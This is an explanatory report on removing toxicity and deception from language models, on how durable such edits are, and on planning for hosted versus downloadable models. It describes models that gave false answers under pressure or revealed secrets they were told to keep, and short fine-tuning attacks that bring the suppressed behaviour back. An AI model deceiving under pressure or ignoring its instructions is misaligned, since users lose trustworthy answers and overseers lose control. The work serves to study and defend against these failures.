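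The researchers collected questions that a model answered correctly in a neutral setting but falsely under pressure. They then trained it to give the same answers under pressure as it gave in the neutral setting. This method, counterfactual distillation, nearly eliminated the deception, but the models also learned to ignore their instructions. For example, when asked to keep a surprise secret, they usually revealed it.

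The improved method, PACT, makes two changes: the model's reasoning first acknowledges the pressure and declines to be swayed by it, and training also includes harmless system prompts, such as ones that set formatting rules or give the model a secret to keep. As judged by another language model, deception fell from 50.4% to 2.5% in the DeepSeek model and from 66.6% to 1.0% in QwQ. The QwQ rates in the table differ slightly because they count false claims by automatic text matching.

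| QwQ-32B | False claims under pressure | After ten deceptive examples | Secrets kept, out of 30 | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 72% | not reported | 27 | 94% |
| Counterfactual distillation | 1.0% | 65% | 2 | 75% |
| The same, hardened | 3.5% | 4.0% | 2 | 71% |
| PACT | 2.8% | 59% | 28 | 94% |

Tang and Khanna call the removal shallow because ten training steps brought most of the deception back. Ten new questions from outside the forget set worked even better on QwQ and almost as well on the DeepSeek model. As a control, they trained the unedited models on ten deceptive examples. Those models then gave in to pressure on only 44% (QwQ) and 31% (DeepSeek) of the questions where they had previously resisted it, so much of the edited models' deception was probably recovered rather than newly learned. But those may be the questions on which the models are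 hardest to sway, so the control could exaggerate the difference. A hundred steps of training on honest answers brought back very little deception.

Their measurements of internal states suggest why. The edited models still detected the pressure, and the edit seemed to work through an opposing shift in late layers, which a few training steps could cancel. DPO makes a similar change in GPT-2 by bypassing toxic neurons.

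At each training step, the hardened version simulates 16 steps of an attacker's training, then trains the model to answer honestly from the weights the attacker would reach. This uses ten times as much compute per step. The hardened version resisted training on ten examples but failed at 25 on QwQ, and tripling the attacker's learning rate also defeated it. Hardening made the models ignore their context even more. The researchers hardened only counterfactual distillation, so it is unknown whether PACT could be hardened without losing its advantages.

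A detoxified model may also stop responding to hostility if training always replaces hostile continuations with civil ones. It could then summarise a harassment complaint as a friendly disagreement. The retain set should therefore include legitimate tasks that involve abusive text, such as summarising it, classifying it and writing dialogue for an unpleasant character.

### Keeping or filtering toxic training data

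A developer who trains a model from scratch can also choose how much toxic text to include in the training data. Li and colleagues argue from their experiment with Olmo-1B that including some makes later detoxification easier because the model forms a clearer internal representation of toxicity.

A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. If the toxicity direction has a cosine of 0.8 with some ordinary feature, removing it shrinks that feature's signal from 1 to 0.6. With a cosine of 0.3, the signal falls only to 0.95. In a tiny network trained on artificial sequences, features overlapped less with others as they became more common in the data. In Olmo, probes detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately on average when the training data included 25% 4chan text. This difference was small but statistically clear, and the best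 parts of the model improved more.

Whether this makes detoxification easier depends on the method. Toxicity in the table runs from 0 to 100, and loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

| Olmo-1B | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean data, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
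| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean data, fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 |
| 10% 4chan, fine-tuning | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| Clean data, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Steering results should be compared at similar losses. At a loss of about 2.85, the model trained on data that included 4chan was much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions gave only a small benefit. The DPO results support the claim most strongly, with large gains on both tests at almost the same loss.

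The paper also reports that jailbreaks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the strongly steered 4chan model, compared with 46% for the clean one. With 200 prompts, chance could explain that gap, and the 4chan model had also lost more of its ability to predict text.

All this concerns suppression. Steering leaves the weights alone, and Li and colleagues did not test whether toxicity returned after further training.

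The strongest evidence for filtering training data comes from O'Brien and colleagues' work on hazardous knowledge, and they doubt that it extends to toxicity. They suggest that filtering works durably for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies that require no precise knowledge. They also tested another team's models, which were trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data.

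Filtering can still reduce toxicity at the start, as Longpre and colleagues showed. Developers also have options between keeping a document and deleting it. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates which training tokens contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their influence during training. It reports up to ten times less toxicity than in models trained without such control. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite toxic text, including 100,000 pairs of 4chan messages, so that the abuse is removed and the useful information is kept. But a model trained only on the rewrites would have fewer examples from which to learn to recognise abuse.

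### Choosing a target

A developer can decide how much durability to pay for by answering four questions:

1. **Who can change the weights?** If only the developer can, suppression under expected use may be enough. If anyone can, the developer has to assume that someone will.
2. **Does anyone plan to fine-tune the model later?** If so, the edit should come after the last round of training where possible. Otherwise, it has to survive realistic fine-tuning.
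3. **How harmful is a rare failure?** The answer sets the highest acceptable rate of toxic output, and therefore how many samples the test needs.
4. **What must the model still do?** This determines the retain set and the limit on lost ability. A moderation tool, for example, has to recognise abuse.

### A hosted chatbot

Suppose a shop runs a chatbot on its own servers and sends 200,000 replies a day. A shallow edit is acceptable here because outsiders can't change the weights. The shop only has to show the weakest of the three claims, that toxic output is rare in the conversations it expects.

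The shop decides that at most one reply in 10,000 may be toxic before screening, or 20 a day. To show this with 95% confidence, it needs about 30,000 independent test replies, including replies to angry customers, and none of them can be toxic. It also screens each reply with a classifier. If the classifier performs as Perspective did on Civil Comments, each day it will miss about four toxic replies and flag about 6,600 harmless ones. The chatbot can write those harmless replies again, which adds a short delay.

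If the shop updates the chatbot every month with new transcripts, it should keep an unedited copy, fine-tune that, and then apply the edit. It can subtract the same contrastive vector each time, though it has to recheck λ, whereas constrained unlearning would need a new training run. The shop could also leave the weights alone and use a method like the one in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026), which adjusts the model's numerical representation of the prompt during generation.

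The answer would be different for a crisis helpline, where one demeaning reply could do serious harm. Showing that the rate of toxic replies is below one in a million would take about three million clean samples, and no classifier is reliable enough to check them on its own. A person should review the replies before they go out, or the helpline shouldn't use the model to write them.

A hosting company that lets customers fine-tune its models is in between, because customers never hold the weights but fine-tuning on their data changes the weights. The company can screen that data, test each fine-tuned model and keep filtering its output.

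### Downloadable weights

Suppose a laboratory wants to publish a model with 8 billion weights. It can't recall downloaded copies or make anyone keep a filter on. It should plan separately for toxicity that returns by accident and toxicity that someone restores on purpose.

Preventing toxicity from returning by accident is the more useful goal. Ordinary fine-tuning can undo a developer's work on toxicity, as it did with Gemma 2B, and a business that downloads a model may not think to check. Before release, the laboratory should fine-tune the edited and unedited models on several datasets that users are likely to choose. After each test, it might require the edited model's toxic rate to be below a fixed limit and clearly below the unedited model's. If the edited model fails, ILU is a reasonable next method to try, because its resistance is strongest against ordinary fine-tuning.

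Deliberate restoration is much harder to prevent, and preventing it would achieve less. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training data may be the main obstacle for someone trying to restore knowledge of biological threats, and note that one research dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. Abusive text is free, so even if the laboratory removed the ability completely, someone could teach it again with public comments. They could also start from another open model. Spending heavily on hardening makes little sense for ordinary insults, but it might be worthwhile if tests showed that the model was unusually good at something more dangerous, such as writing threats tailored to a particular person.

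A laboratory that plans to publish its model's weights has a reason to include less abuse in the training data. A company that hosts its model can steer it in every conversation, so it may benefit from the clearer representation of toxicity that some toxic data provides. But anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without steering, and in the Olmo experiment the unsteered 4chan model was more toxic than the clean one on both tests. The changes made by DPO would stay in the weights, but nobody has tested how long its larger benefit lasts under further training.

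The laboratory should call the result suppression unless a relearning test against a suitable control supports a stronger claim. Even passing that test would not be enough if some of the abusive training text named private individuals who had a legal right to have it deleted. The laboratory would then have to remove the influence of those particular documents, and the only sure way to do that is to retrain the model without them.
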